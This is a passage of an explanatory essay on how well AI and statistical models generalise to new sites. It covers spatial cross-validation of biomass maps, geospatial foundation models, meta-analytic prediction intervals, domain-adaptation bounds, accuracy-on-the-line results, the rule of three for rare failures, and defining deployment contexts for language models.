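A prediction inside the area can still be poor, because the cross-validation error that applies there may be large. The index also covers only the variables in the model. Two forests could have the same climate and look the same to a satellite, but differ in biomass because of something nobody recorded, such as past logging. The index is also harder to apply to language models, because they have no short, fixed list of predictors from which to calculate a distance.

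### When a spatial hold-out is too harsh

Testing on held-out places is the wrong test for some purposes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the research focus on new locations doesn't match what ecologists need in practice, and calls for evaluating models over the course of a camera deployment. An ecologist who leaves a camera in one place for years mostly needs to know how the model will perform there next season.

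Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) make a broader objection in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over every cell. Many cells may lie close to training points, where predictions are easier, and a test that excludes them will make the map look less accurate than it is. They argue that the sound method is to select test cells at random from the whole map, with known probabilities, and take new measurements there. Because the selection is random, the estimate is unbiased however similar neighbouring cells are.

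They tested the argument on a rectangle of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error of any model. They drew 500 cells as training data, fitted a random forest, and estimated its error by several methods, repeating the procedure 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

A separate random sample estimated accuracy correctly on average every time. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread across the region, but it overestimated accuracy when they were clustered. Both spatial methods underestimated accuracy under all three patterns of training cells. The worse of the two removed all training cells within 350 km of each test cell.

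This weakens the claim that an *R²* of 0.14 is the true accuracy of a biomass map, but it does not make 0.53 credible. The African plots formed dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for plots arranged this way. The curve of accuracy against distance is more useful than either figure. Ploton and colleagues used it to give each square of their map its own expected *R²*, based on its distance from the nearest surveyed square.

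Meyer and Pebesma (2022) replied in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*. They accept that a random sample of the whole map is the best basis for a test, but doubt that anyone will collect one worldwide when each point requires a visit to sample soil or count worms. Existing global datasets combine data from past studies and are concentrated heavily in Europe and North America. They argue that a test using such data should reproduce the distances between the training data and the places where the map makes predictions. If all the data come from a few clusters, even this is impossible, and nobody can properly estimate the map's overall accuracy.

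Linnenbrink and colleagues applied the idea in an extension of the Amazon simulation. They chose the folds so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points matched the distances from the map's cells to their nearest training points. These folds gave reliable estimates whether the training points were spread out, clustered or missing from part of the region. Random cross-validation was reliable only when the training points were spread out.

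When the model had to predict a new region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including the spatial and matched versions. Counting only the predictions within the area of applicability made the estimates more accurate. A spatial hold-out can therefore underestimate performance if the model will mostly be used near its training data, and overestimate it if the new region differs from the training regions more than they differ from one another.

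The developer of a chatbot faces a similar choice. Holding out whole deployment contexts would help to estimate performance in unfamiliar ones, but would probably understate average performance if most requests resemble the development data. A random sample of all the requests users will make would avoid this bias, but it is harder to obtain than a random sample of a map, because nobody can list those requests before release as a mapmaker can list every cell.

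### Pretrained Earth-observation models

The models so far each had one task, but since the early 2020s researchers have also built geospatial foundation models, which learn general patterns from large archives of satellite data, mostly without labels. Users then adapt them with fairly few labelled examples to tasks such as mapping crops, floods or buildings. These models are broader than a biomass model but not open-ended like a chatbot, because each adapted version produces a fixed kind of output. Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari (2026) warn in a review, *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models*, that tests on random pixels may overstate accuracy for these models too, because of spatial autocorrelation.

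Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, tested the foundation model Presto for WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency. The two tasks were telling cropland from other land and identifying the crop. For each task, they compared performance on a random split with performance on countries whose labels they had withheld, including Spain, Latvia, Tanzania and Ethiopia. They also trained the same network from scratch to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the network's design. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct; 1 is perfect.

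| Task and model | Random split | Withheld countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland: decision trees | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.051 |
| Cropland: Presto from scratch | 0.810 | 0.705 | 0.105 |
| Cropland: Presto, pretrained | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.032 |
| Crop type: decision trees | 0.728 | 0.563 | 0.165 |
| Crop type: Presto from scratch | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.162 |
| Crop type: Presto, pretrained | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.159 |

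Pretraining raised every score. It removed more than two-thirds of the network's gap on the cropland task, but almost none on the harder task of identifying crops. The averages combine countries with very different scores. On cropland, the pretrained model scored 0.91 in Argentina and 0.44 in Tanzania.

Some of the gap may not be due to unfamiliarity, since the withheld countries could be harder to map and the random split did not test the models on the same fields. The test was also lenient in one respect, because Presto's developers had pretrained it on images from around the world. Butsko and colleagues therefore withheld the labels for these countries but not necessarily the images. Testers of language models have the same problem when they withhold a deployment context, since text from that context may already be in the training data.

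In *Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model*, Houriez, Pilarski and colleagues (2025) found that models lost more accuracy in a new country when they had to distinguish more vegetation types. AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, summarises each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers per year. The researchers trained models to predict vegetation type from these numbers, using labels from Alaska and the northern United States, then tested them on two strips of Canada along the border. With 13 broad vegetation types, the best model's accuracy fell from 0.81 on withheld American tiles to 0.73 in Canada. With 80 narrower types, it fell from 0.71 to 0.48.

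On the 80 types, a random forest outscored a neural network by 0.71 to 0.66 in the United States, but both scored 0.48 in Canada. The American test tiles lay among the training tiles, so the random forest may have gained its lead from nearby training tiles, as in central Africa. With 13 types, the same random forest was 83% accurate in the Canadian strip beside Alaska and 69% accurate in the strip along the southern border.

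In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on more varied places solves the problem. They pretrained the same model on 700,000 images from a single continent, or on the same number spread evenly over six. The model pretrained only on Europe did best, both on worldwide tests and on tests within individual continents. In one worldwide test of recognising places such as airports and solar farms, it was 33% accurate and the global model 23%. Across ten pretraining datasets, performance was only weakly related to geographic variety but strongly related to variety in the light values within each image. Ten datasets and one type of model are not enough to settle the cause, but a developer cannot cite worldwide training data as proof that a model will work worldwide.

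In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) kept the places the same and degraded the images instead. They tested 16 image models, some pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and others on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images the two groups were almost equally accurate (0.85 and 0.84). At the middle level of cloud, the average accuracy of all 16 models fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and pretraining on satellite images did not make the models more stable.

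Some of that fall was unavoidable, because thick cloud hides the ground. A well-calibrated model would have become less confident at the same rate, but nearly all of these became overconfident, the satellite-trained ones more so. On the two datasets where every model received identical colour images, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 0.02 for both groups on clean images. At the middle level of cloud, it averaged 0.44 for the satellite-trained models and 0.25 for the others. The ranking of models by calibration on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. Neither rescaling the models' confidence on clean images nor averaging several classifiers fixed the problem. A user who sent only the least confident predictions for human review would therefore have missed many of the errors.

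## What scores at known sites say about the next one

The hospital audits and the tests on held-out places show how a model's score varies among sites already tested. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software wants to know how it will perform at an untested site. Statisticians can estimate this from the scores at tested sites with random-effects meta-analysis, a method for combining the results of separate studies.

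### Site differences and sampling error

Every site has a true score, meaning the score the model would get there on an unlimited number of cases. Random-effects meta-analysis treats the true scores as varying around a mean μ with variance τ², the between-site variance. A real test uses a limited number of cases, which adds sampling error. The observed score at site *i* is therefore

*y*<sub>i</sub> = μ + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub>

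where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the gap between that site's true score and the mean, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is the sampling error. More cases from the same site reduce *e*<sub>i</sub> but do nothing to *u*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose a language model answers about 80% of items correctly, and its true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across deployment contexts. A developer tests it on 10,000 items from one context. The usual formula correctly gives a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points, for accuracy in that context. If the developer uses the same score to estimate mean accuracy across all contexts, the standard error is √(5² + 0.4²), or about 5 points.

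Now suppose the developer tests 100 items from each of 20 contexts. Sampling error within each context is 4 points, so a single context's score typically differs from the overall mean by √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points. The average of 20 such scores typically differs from it by 6.4 / √20, or about 1.4 points. This test uses a fifth as many items and is more than three times as precise.

| Test design | Total items | Standard error by the usual formula | Actual standard error of the mean |
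|---|---|---|---|
| 1 context, 10,000 items | 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 20 contexts, 100 items each | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 contexts, 500 items each | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 contexts, 100 items each | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 contexts, 1 item each | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The usual formula is right only in the last row, where every item comes from a different context. In the other rows it understates the error, because items from one context, such as repeated photographs from one camera, tend to share that context's difficulties. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that patients at one hospital resemble one another in the same way.

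Testing one item per context is the most efficient way to estimate the mean, but it gives no information about τ, because one right or wrong answer is almost no evidence of accuracy in that context. With 100 items in each of 20 contexts, the developer can estimate τ by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the observed scores. The observed variance would be about 41 (6.4²) and the sampling variance 16 (4²), which leaves 25 for τ², so τ is 5 points.

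### The prediction interval

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true score at one new site is likely to fall. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives an approximate 95% prediction interval for a model's performance in a "new but similar" study:

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean. The new site's true score differs from the true mean by about τ, and the estimated mean is off by about SE, so the formula adds the two variances. The multiplier *t* comes from the *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of tested sites. It is larger when there are few sites, because τ is then estimated poorly.

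In the test with 20 contexts, *t* is 2.10 and the prediction interval is 80 ± 2.10 × √(5² + 1.4²), or about 69% to 91%. The confidence interval for the mean is only 77% to 83%. Adding more contexts would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width. The prediction interval would never become much narrower than 70% to 90%, because more testing improves the estimate of how much contexts differ but doesn't reduce the differences.

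With few sites, the prediction interval can be too wide to be useful. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems. With four sites, *t* is 4.30, and the formula gives a prediction interval of about 0.48 to 0.98 for a fifth system, even if sampling error at each site is negligible. The lower end is worse than guessing, which is unrealistic for a product that did well at all four. Most of the width comes from having only four sites to estimate τ, and including more patients at those sites would not fix that. If τ were known to equal the observed spread, the interval would be about 0.74 to 0.95.

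Even a sensible-looking interval can mislead, because its endpoints don't show how uncertain τ is. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends also reporting a confidence interval for τ.

### A COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight published models that predict whether a patient admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will die. One of them, the Wang clinical model, needs only a patient's age and history of hypertension or heart disease. Most hospitals record these, so the researchers could test it in 24 cohorts. Its Chinese developers had reported an AUROC of 0.88 on their development data, but the mean across the 24 cohorts was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.80, prediction interval 0.63 to 0.87).

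The researchers did the calculation on the logit scale, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), because an interval on the ordinary scale can run past 1. An AUROC of 0.77 is 1.21 on this scale. The published intervals imply that τ was about 0.32 and SE about 0.09, and *t* for 24 cohorts is 2.07:

1.21 ± 2.07 × √(0.32² + 0.09²) = 1.21 ± 0.69

This gives 0.52 to 1.90, which converts back to AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.87. If SE were zero, meaning that the researchers knew the mean exactly, the interval would be the same to two decimal places. Nearly all the uncertainty about the next hospital comes from real differences between hospitals. (Half the cohorts had fewer than about 283 patients, according to Van Calster and colleagues, so their raw AUROCs also varied by chance, but τ leaves that variation out.)

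Calibration varied even more. On average, 35% fewer patients died than the Wang model predicted, but the prediction interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore have anywhere from about a quarter of the deaths the model predicts to almost twice as many. Another of the eight models, by Xie and colleagues, was almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a ratio of 0.96, but its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28.

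The two kinds of interval differ more in width when there are many sites. In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016), Riley, Ensor and colleagues analysed QRISK2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 364 British general practices. The confidence interval for its mean AUROC was 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide.

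A user can look up some of the causes of this variation in advance. Riley and colleagues found that QRISK2's AUROC was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers, so a practice that knows its patients' ages and smoking rates can forecast its own AUROC within a narrower range than the general interval.

Local data can also reduce the variation between sites. Riley and colleagues describe a model of breast cancer mortality that researchers tested in eight countries. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, had a prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58. Re-estimating the baseline death rate in each country narrowed the interval to 0.93 to 1.08. This adjustment requires outcome data from each country, so a developer can't make it for a site that has no data yet.

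### The domain-adaptation bound

A prediction interval requires scores from several sites. Theorists of domain adaptation, the study of how to move a model from one source of data to another, have tried to work from a single site plus some measure of how different the next one is. Their best-known result is an upper limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved, and which *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes as

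ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + β

The left side is the error of a classifier *h* at the target, the new site. The first term on the right is its error at the source, where the developer tested it.

The second term is a distance between the two sites. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains it in terms of how often two classifiers disagree with each other at each site. Half the distance, ½ *d*, is the largest change in that rate from one site to the other among all pairs of classifiers of the type the developer is using.

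The last term, β, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of this type can achieve.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases at the source. The pair with the largest change disagrees on 5% of cases at the source and 30% at the target, so ½ *d* is 25 points. If β is 4 points, the classifier's error at the target is at most 39%, but it could also be 10% or lower.

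The joint error, β, captures concept shift, which the distance can miss. For example, "coke" means different things in different regions, so the cases in two regions can be identical, and the distance zero, even though a classifier that is right in one region is wrong in the other. β is then large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that when the joint error is large, no classifier does well at both sites, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to find one that does well at the target.

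A developer rarely knows the distance between the two sites. Estimating it takes a large set of unlabelled cases from both, according to *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014). A hospital may be able to supply them, but before release a chatbot developer has no sample from uses that don't exist yet. The joint error is even harder to estimate because that requires correct answers for cases at the target site, and anyone with enough of those can measure the model's error there directly.

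For flexible models, the distance can also be so large that the bound is useless. A network like the one Zech and colleagues trained can tell two hospital systems' X-rays apart almost perfectly. Compared with a network that always gives the same answer, it agrees on nearly every image from one system and disagrees on nearly every image from the other. The disagreement rate therefore changes by almost 100 percentage points between the systems, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. A pneumonia model might still work well at both systems, but the bound can't be used to show that.

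### Accuracy on the line

Experiments have found far more regularity than the bound implies. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many image models on the same kind of data, scored each one on familiar and shifted test sets, and plotted one score against the other. They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

On many shifts, plotting models' scores on the shifted data against their scores on familiar data gave points close to a straight line. A model that scored higher than another on familiar data nearly always scored higher on the shifted data. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in scores on images from later years (*R²* = 0.984). For camera-trap photographs from new locations, *R²* was 0.88 among models pretrained on everyday photographs and 0.54 among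 models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data mostly moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues cite similar trends in language processing.

The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a normal curve that has that share of the area below it (50% becomes 0, and 97.7% becomes 2). To show how such a line can arise, the researchers analysed a simple case in which two classes of data each follow a normal distribution. If the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and their spread by γ, then in high dimensions

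Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that is 90% accurate on the old data is about 82% accurate on the new. One that is 99% accurate on the old data is about 95% accurate on the new.

This makes the line useful for choosing between models, since the model that scores higher at the known site also scores higher at the new one. A developer can't use it alone to predict how large the drop will be at a new site, because the slope differs from shift to shift. To find the slope, someone has to test several models at the new site. A developer with older models already in use could do that, then forecast the next model's score there from its score at the known site. The forecast would be doubtful if the new model had been trained on different data. Pretrained models followed a different line from the others on the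 camera-trap images, but the same line on the satellite images.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In one, models that detected breast cancer in tissue images were tested at a new hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so choosing among them by their scores at the familiar hospitals would have been choosing almost at random. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

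Later work has looked at when the line breaks. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can reverse it, so that models with higher home scores do worse after the shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is partly a product of which tests researchers use. They work out when a shift can expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and prove that the line disappears in those cases. Most of the standard benchmarks they checked still show the line. This suggests that the shortcuts in those benchmarks keep working after the shift, so the benchmarks can't reveal whether a model relies on them.

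An average can also hide a reversal within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between home accuracy and new accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which models with higher home accuracy did worse, and found 55,000 (77% of the total) on which the correlation was −0.60. The models with higher home accuracy must have gained their overall lead on the remaining 23%. On the 55,000, the conditions on which they did worse included some that affect the lining of the lungs.

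The researchers used one group of models to pick the images and another to check the result, which reduces the risk that the search turned up a pattern by chance. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the same size and was almost zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. In a collection of online comments that models classified as toxic or not, about half the test set showed a weaker reversal. However, the researchers chose the images for this property, and a real hospital might not have such a group of patients. A negative correlation also shows only that the ranking of models is wrong for these patients, not how much accuracy the models lose.

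There is less evidence about general-purpose models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which had no task-specific training, the correlation on the selected images stayed between 0.62 and 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

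### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The calculations so far concern accuracy, where a test produces plenty of errors to count. Many safety tests look for behaviour so rare that the test may find none. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

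(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 test conversations can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure, which are easier to get from real traffic than from a purpose-built test.

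The rule counts independent cases, so it has the same problem here as with the 10,000 items from one context. Suppose the 10,000 conversations come from 20 contexts, 500 from each, and the failure occurs only in certain contexts, where it is common enough for 500 conversations to reveal it. The developer then has 20 independent cases rather than 10,000. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 14%, so as many as one context in seven could have the problem.

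The rule also fails for attackers, who don't pick their requests at random. A request that comes up once in a billion ordinary conversations can become common within a day if somebody publishes it. Miller and colleagues note a similar limit in their simple model, where the relation between accuracy on old and new data can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

### The next site as a draw from the same population

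Prediction intervals work only if the next site resembles a draw from the same population as the tested ones. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the formula requires the new study's true result to come from the same normal distribution as the others, independently of the estimated mean. Similarly, the rule of three requires new cases to come from the same population as the tested cases, and a forecast from accuracy on the line requires the new model to follow the pattern of the older ones.

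Researchers seldom choose their sites at random. Riley and colleagues warn that the studies that share patient data may not be representative of the evidence. In the COVID-19 study by de Jong and colleagues, seven of the 27 groups of patients came from hospitals in a single Iowa network, while all the Dutch patients in one international registry counted as one group. Every patient was admitted by April 2021, mostly before vaccines were widely used, so the interval of 0.63 to 0.87 is a forecast for another hospital early in the pandemic. Hospitals with vaccinated patients and newer treatments belong to a different population, and their AUROCs could fall outside the interval much more often than one time in 20.

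For large datasets, Riley and colleagues suggest keeping at least 20 sites out of development and picking them in advance to cover a wide range of patients and settings. This makes a developer more likely to find the places where a model does badly. But the mean and τ then depend partly on which sites the developer picked, so the 95% interval is no longer guaranteed to contain a typical site's score 95% of the time.

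A statistician could draw hospitals at random from a national list, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's deployment contexts form a population that can be sampled this way. If a developer tests 20 familiar uses, such as tutoring, coding and customer service, and the scores give an interval of 69% to 91%, that interval is a reasonable forecast for a twenty-first use of the same sort. It may not hold for a use that somebody invents after release.

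## What counts as a site for a general-purpose model

A tester has to decide where one of a chatbot's deployment contexts ends and the next begins, whereas hospitals are easy to tell apart because each has its own address, staff and scanners. To use the methods of multi-site validation, the tester must be able to list the contexts, sample from the list and keep some of them out of development. Performance should also vary more between contexts than within them. Otherwise, a test on a new context mostly repeats the earlier test and misses the variation within each context.

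### Units, treatments, observations and settings

Social scientists faced a similar problem in generalising from experiments. In 1982 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided every experiment into four elements. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) simplify his scheme in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*. Units are the people or cases studied, treatments are what they receive, observations are the measurements, and settings are the places and circumstances. Lowercase utos stands for the instances a study used, and uppercase UTOS stands for the domain the researcher asked about. \*UTOS stands for units, treatments, measurements and settings that the study did not observe directly.

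Suppose a tester runs a coding agent on 500 bug reports from open-source projects. The utos are those reports, one scaffold, one scoring script and one test server. The UTOS might be bug fixing in open-source software generally. A bank that wants the agent to maintain its payroll system is asking about the starred domain, since its bugs, tools, standards and staff all differ from those in the test.

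Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, call an element of an experiment random if researchers draw it by chance from a wider population, and fixed if they set it deliberately. In most experiments only one of the four elements is random, typically the units. An ordinary margin of error allows for chance only in the random element, so it covers results on other bug reports but not results with other scaffolds or at other companies.

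*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population has a larger margin of error, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the population. Even that estimate covers only new questions of the same kind.

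### Possible boundaries

The closest equivalent to a hospital is a customer or product. A developer knows which companies pay for access, so it can list them, sample them and keep one company's traffic out of development. But the list may have gaps. For example, the usage data in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) include software requests from businesses only if they reach Claude directly through Anthropic.

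Those data also show that people use the same model differently in different products. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude made more of the decisions in the coding agent Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. These figures measure delegation rather than success, but a user who gives one instruction has fewer chances to correct a mistake. A general chat service is still a poor choice of site, because it covers almost every kind of use.

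A developer can easily hold out scaffolds, tuning its safety instructions on some and testing them on another. Listing every scaffold is impractical, because ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations before anyone edits a prompt. Customers also keep changing the system after release. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can teach a model through examples in the prompt or connect it to tools and databases, which blurs the line between development and deployment. External validation tests a finished model, but a customer who adds a database is arguably still building one. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes work, therefore has testers record whether they supplied such material. A test that includes it compares deployments rather than models.

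Lists of tasks and occupations already exist. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks on its chat service, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The other tasks share at most 76%, so an average one would appear only two or three times in a random sample of 10,000 conversations. Tasks with the same average score can also differ in how performance varies. NIST reports that a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, while the models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the argument problems.

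Sampling a benchmark's subtasks doesn't account for tasks missing from the benchmark. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) examines how many test conditions researchers need before a ranking of models holds. For a large language-model benchmark, it treats the tasks as fixed and draws subtasks at random from those already included. The result therefore applies to that pool, not to tasks the benchmark's designers never thought of.

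Languages and countries are easier to list completely, and they matter a great deal for some work, such as legal questions, where the correct answer depends on the jurisdiction. But users within a country can also be very different. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026), people with at least six months' use still had an advantage after controls for task, model, country and use case. Experience may not be the whole cause, since people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

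User groups are hard to sample because nobody has a complete list of users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, therefore recruited mainly through technology forums, and 79.5% of its respondents used such tools daily. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for real-world trials, suggests recruiting extra people from groups that would otherwise be missing, including people who don't use AI but feel its effects, though this only helps with groups the tester has thought of.

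Time periods are easy to list, and a later period is the only context that a developer can be sure was not in the training data, but the developer cannot sample it before release. The mix of uses can change quickly, and any overall average can change with it. Personal conversations made up about 35% of Claude's chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

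The presence of other agents is the hardest boundary to work with, because those agents may belong to other companies, which can replace them without notice, and because they respond to whatever the tested model does. A tester can leave one partner model out of development, but has no list of future partners to sample from. Testers would need experiments to find out how much performance changes with the scaffold or with other agents.

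None of these boundaries is enough alone, so a usable definition has to combine them. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes each side of an inference by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The population must be a rule for which cases count. "Legal tasks" is too vague, because a tester could treat exam questions and a law firm's requests as one population. With all five fields filled in, a deployment context is specific enough for two people to agree on whether a conversation belongs to it.

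### One model in three uses

Suppose one model reviews contracts, fixes code and answers health questions.

| | Contract review | Coding | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Model, clause library and lawyer's check | Model, code editor and automatic tests | Model in a public chat app |
| Population | Supplier contracts that reach one company's lawyers | Bug reports in one company's software | Questions about new symptoms from adults |
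| Conditions | The lawyer reads every report | An engineer approves each change | Nobody reviews the answer |
| Outcome | A harmful clause remains in the signed contract | A change breaks something the tests don't cover | The person delays care they need |
| Period | Until the clause library changes | Until the tools change | Until the next model update |
| To test a new context, hold out | Another company | Another company's software | Another group of users |

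Treating each task in the column headings as a site can hide larger differences between groups of users. Suppose the model does well in 95% of coding cases, 85% of contracts and 70% of health conversations. Suppose also that half the health conversations are with clinicians who supply every relevant finding, and half are with members of the public who leave findings out. If the model handles 90% of the clinicians' conversations well and 50% of the public's, the gap between the two groups is 40 points, compared with 25 points between coding and health.

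A developer who treated "health" as a single site could exclude it from development, test the model on cases written by clinicians and report a score of 90%. The test would be external in one sense but would still miss the users for whom the model works worst. Mukundan and colleagues make the related point that a model's success on diagnostic cases that include all the relevant findings doesn't establish that it can ask the right questions when some are missing.

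The right grouping also depends on the use. Contracts based on the same supplier's template resemble one another, and so do bugs in the same program. A random split of either could therefore mislead in the same way as a random split of neighbouring forest plots.

### What "held out" can mean

A hospital can keep its records out of a risk model's development, but a language model's training data may already include sample contracts, public code and medical forums. NIST addresses this with a testing programme that uses datasets its staff keep from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026. Keeping the data secret stops a model from learning the test answers but doesn't make the context new, because a secret contract may still resemble thousands on the web.

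As with maps, such familiarity inflates the score only if the test cases are closer to the training data than the cases the model will handle in use. That might happen if a tester used published contracts to predict how well a model would perform on a company's private ones.

Training on user conversations also changes which uses count as external. If a developer trains its next model on this year's traffic, a test drawn from the same traffic gives an in-distribution score. That score may predict performance well for the users whose conversations went into training. Customers who don't allow training on their data are missing from both the training set and the test, and their uses may be the least familiar to the model.

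A developer that can't keep a context out of the original training can still keep it out of later fine-tuning and out of the choice of prompts, filters and thresholds. A good score then supports the weaker claim that those choices carry over to the context, though the model may have been trained on similar material. Reynolds advises matching what is held out to the claim: whole templates for a claim about new templates, whole offices for new offices, and a later block of time for the future. Repeated answers from one model don't count as evidence about other models.

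Even where ordinary sites exist, developers often do not test their models at them. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness tests and only 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites.

### A distribution over conversations

One response is to define the boundaries away. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a probability distribution *Q* of tasks:

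*E*<sub>G</sub>(*M*) = E<sub>*t*∼*Q*</sub>[*f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*)]

Here *f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) is model *M*'s score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. They argue that this needs only a sample of tasks that is diverse and representative at the time of the evaluation, not a fixed set of core tasks or a theory of intelligence.

The choice of *Q* can matter as much as the choice of model. If coding makes up 70% of use, contracts 10% and health questions 20%, the model in the example above scores 89%. If coding falls to 30% and health questions rise to 60%, it scores 79%. Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide different patterns of failure, and propose also plotting how performance falls as tasks get harder. But their curve still averages over *Q* at each level of difficulty.

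Mukundan and colleagues question where *Q* comes from. Assigning a probability to every possible conversation doesn't show that future conversations will follow those probabilities. Past conversations alone can't identify the process that produces future ones either, because what users type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the workflow. A tester therefore has to say which population or process the test represents and why it is the right one for the intended use. Without that justification, the benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee for that use.

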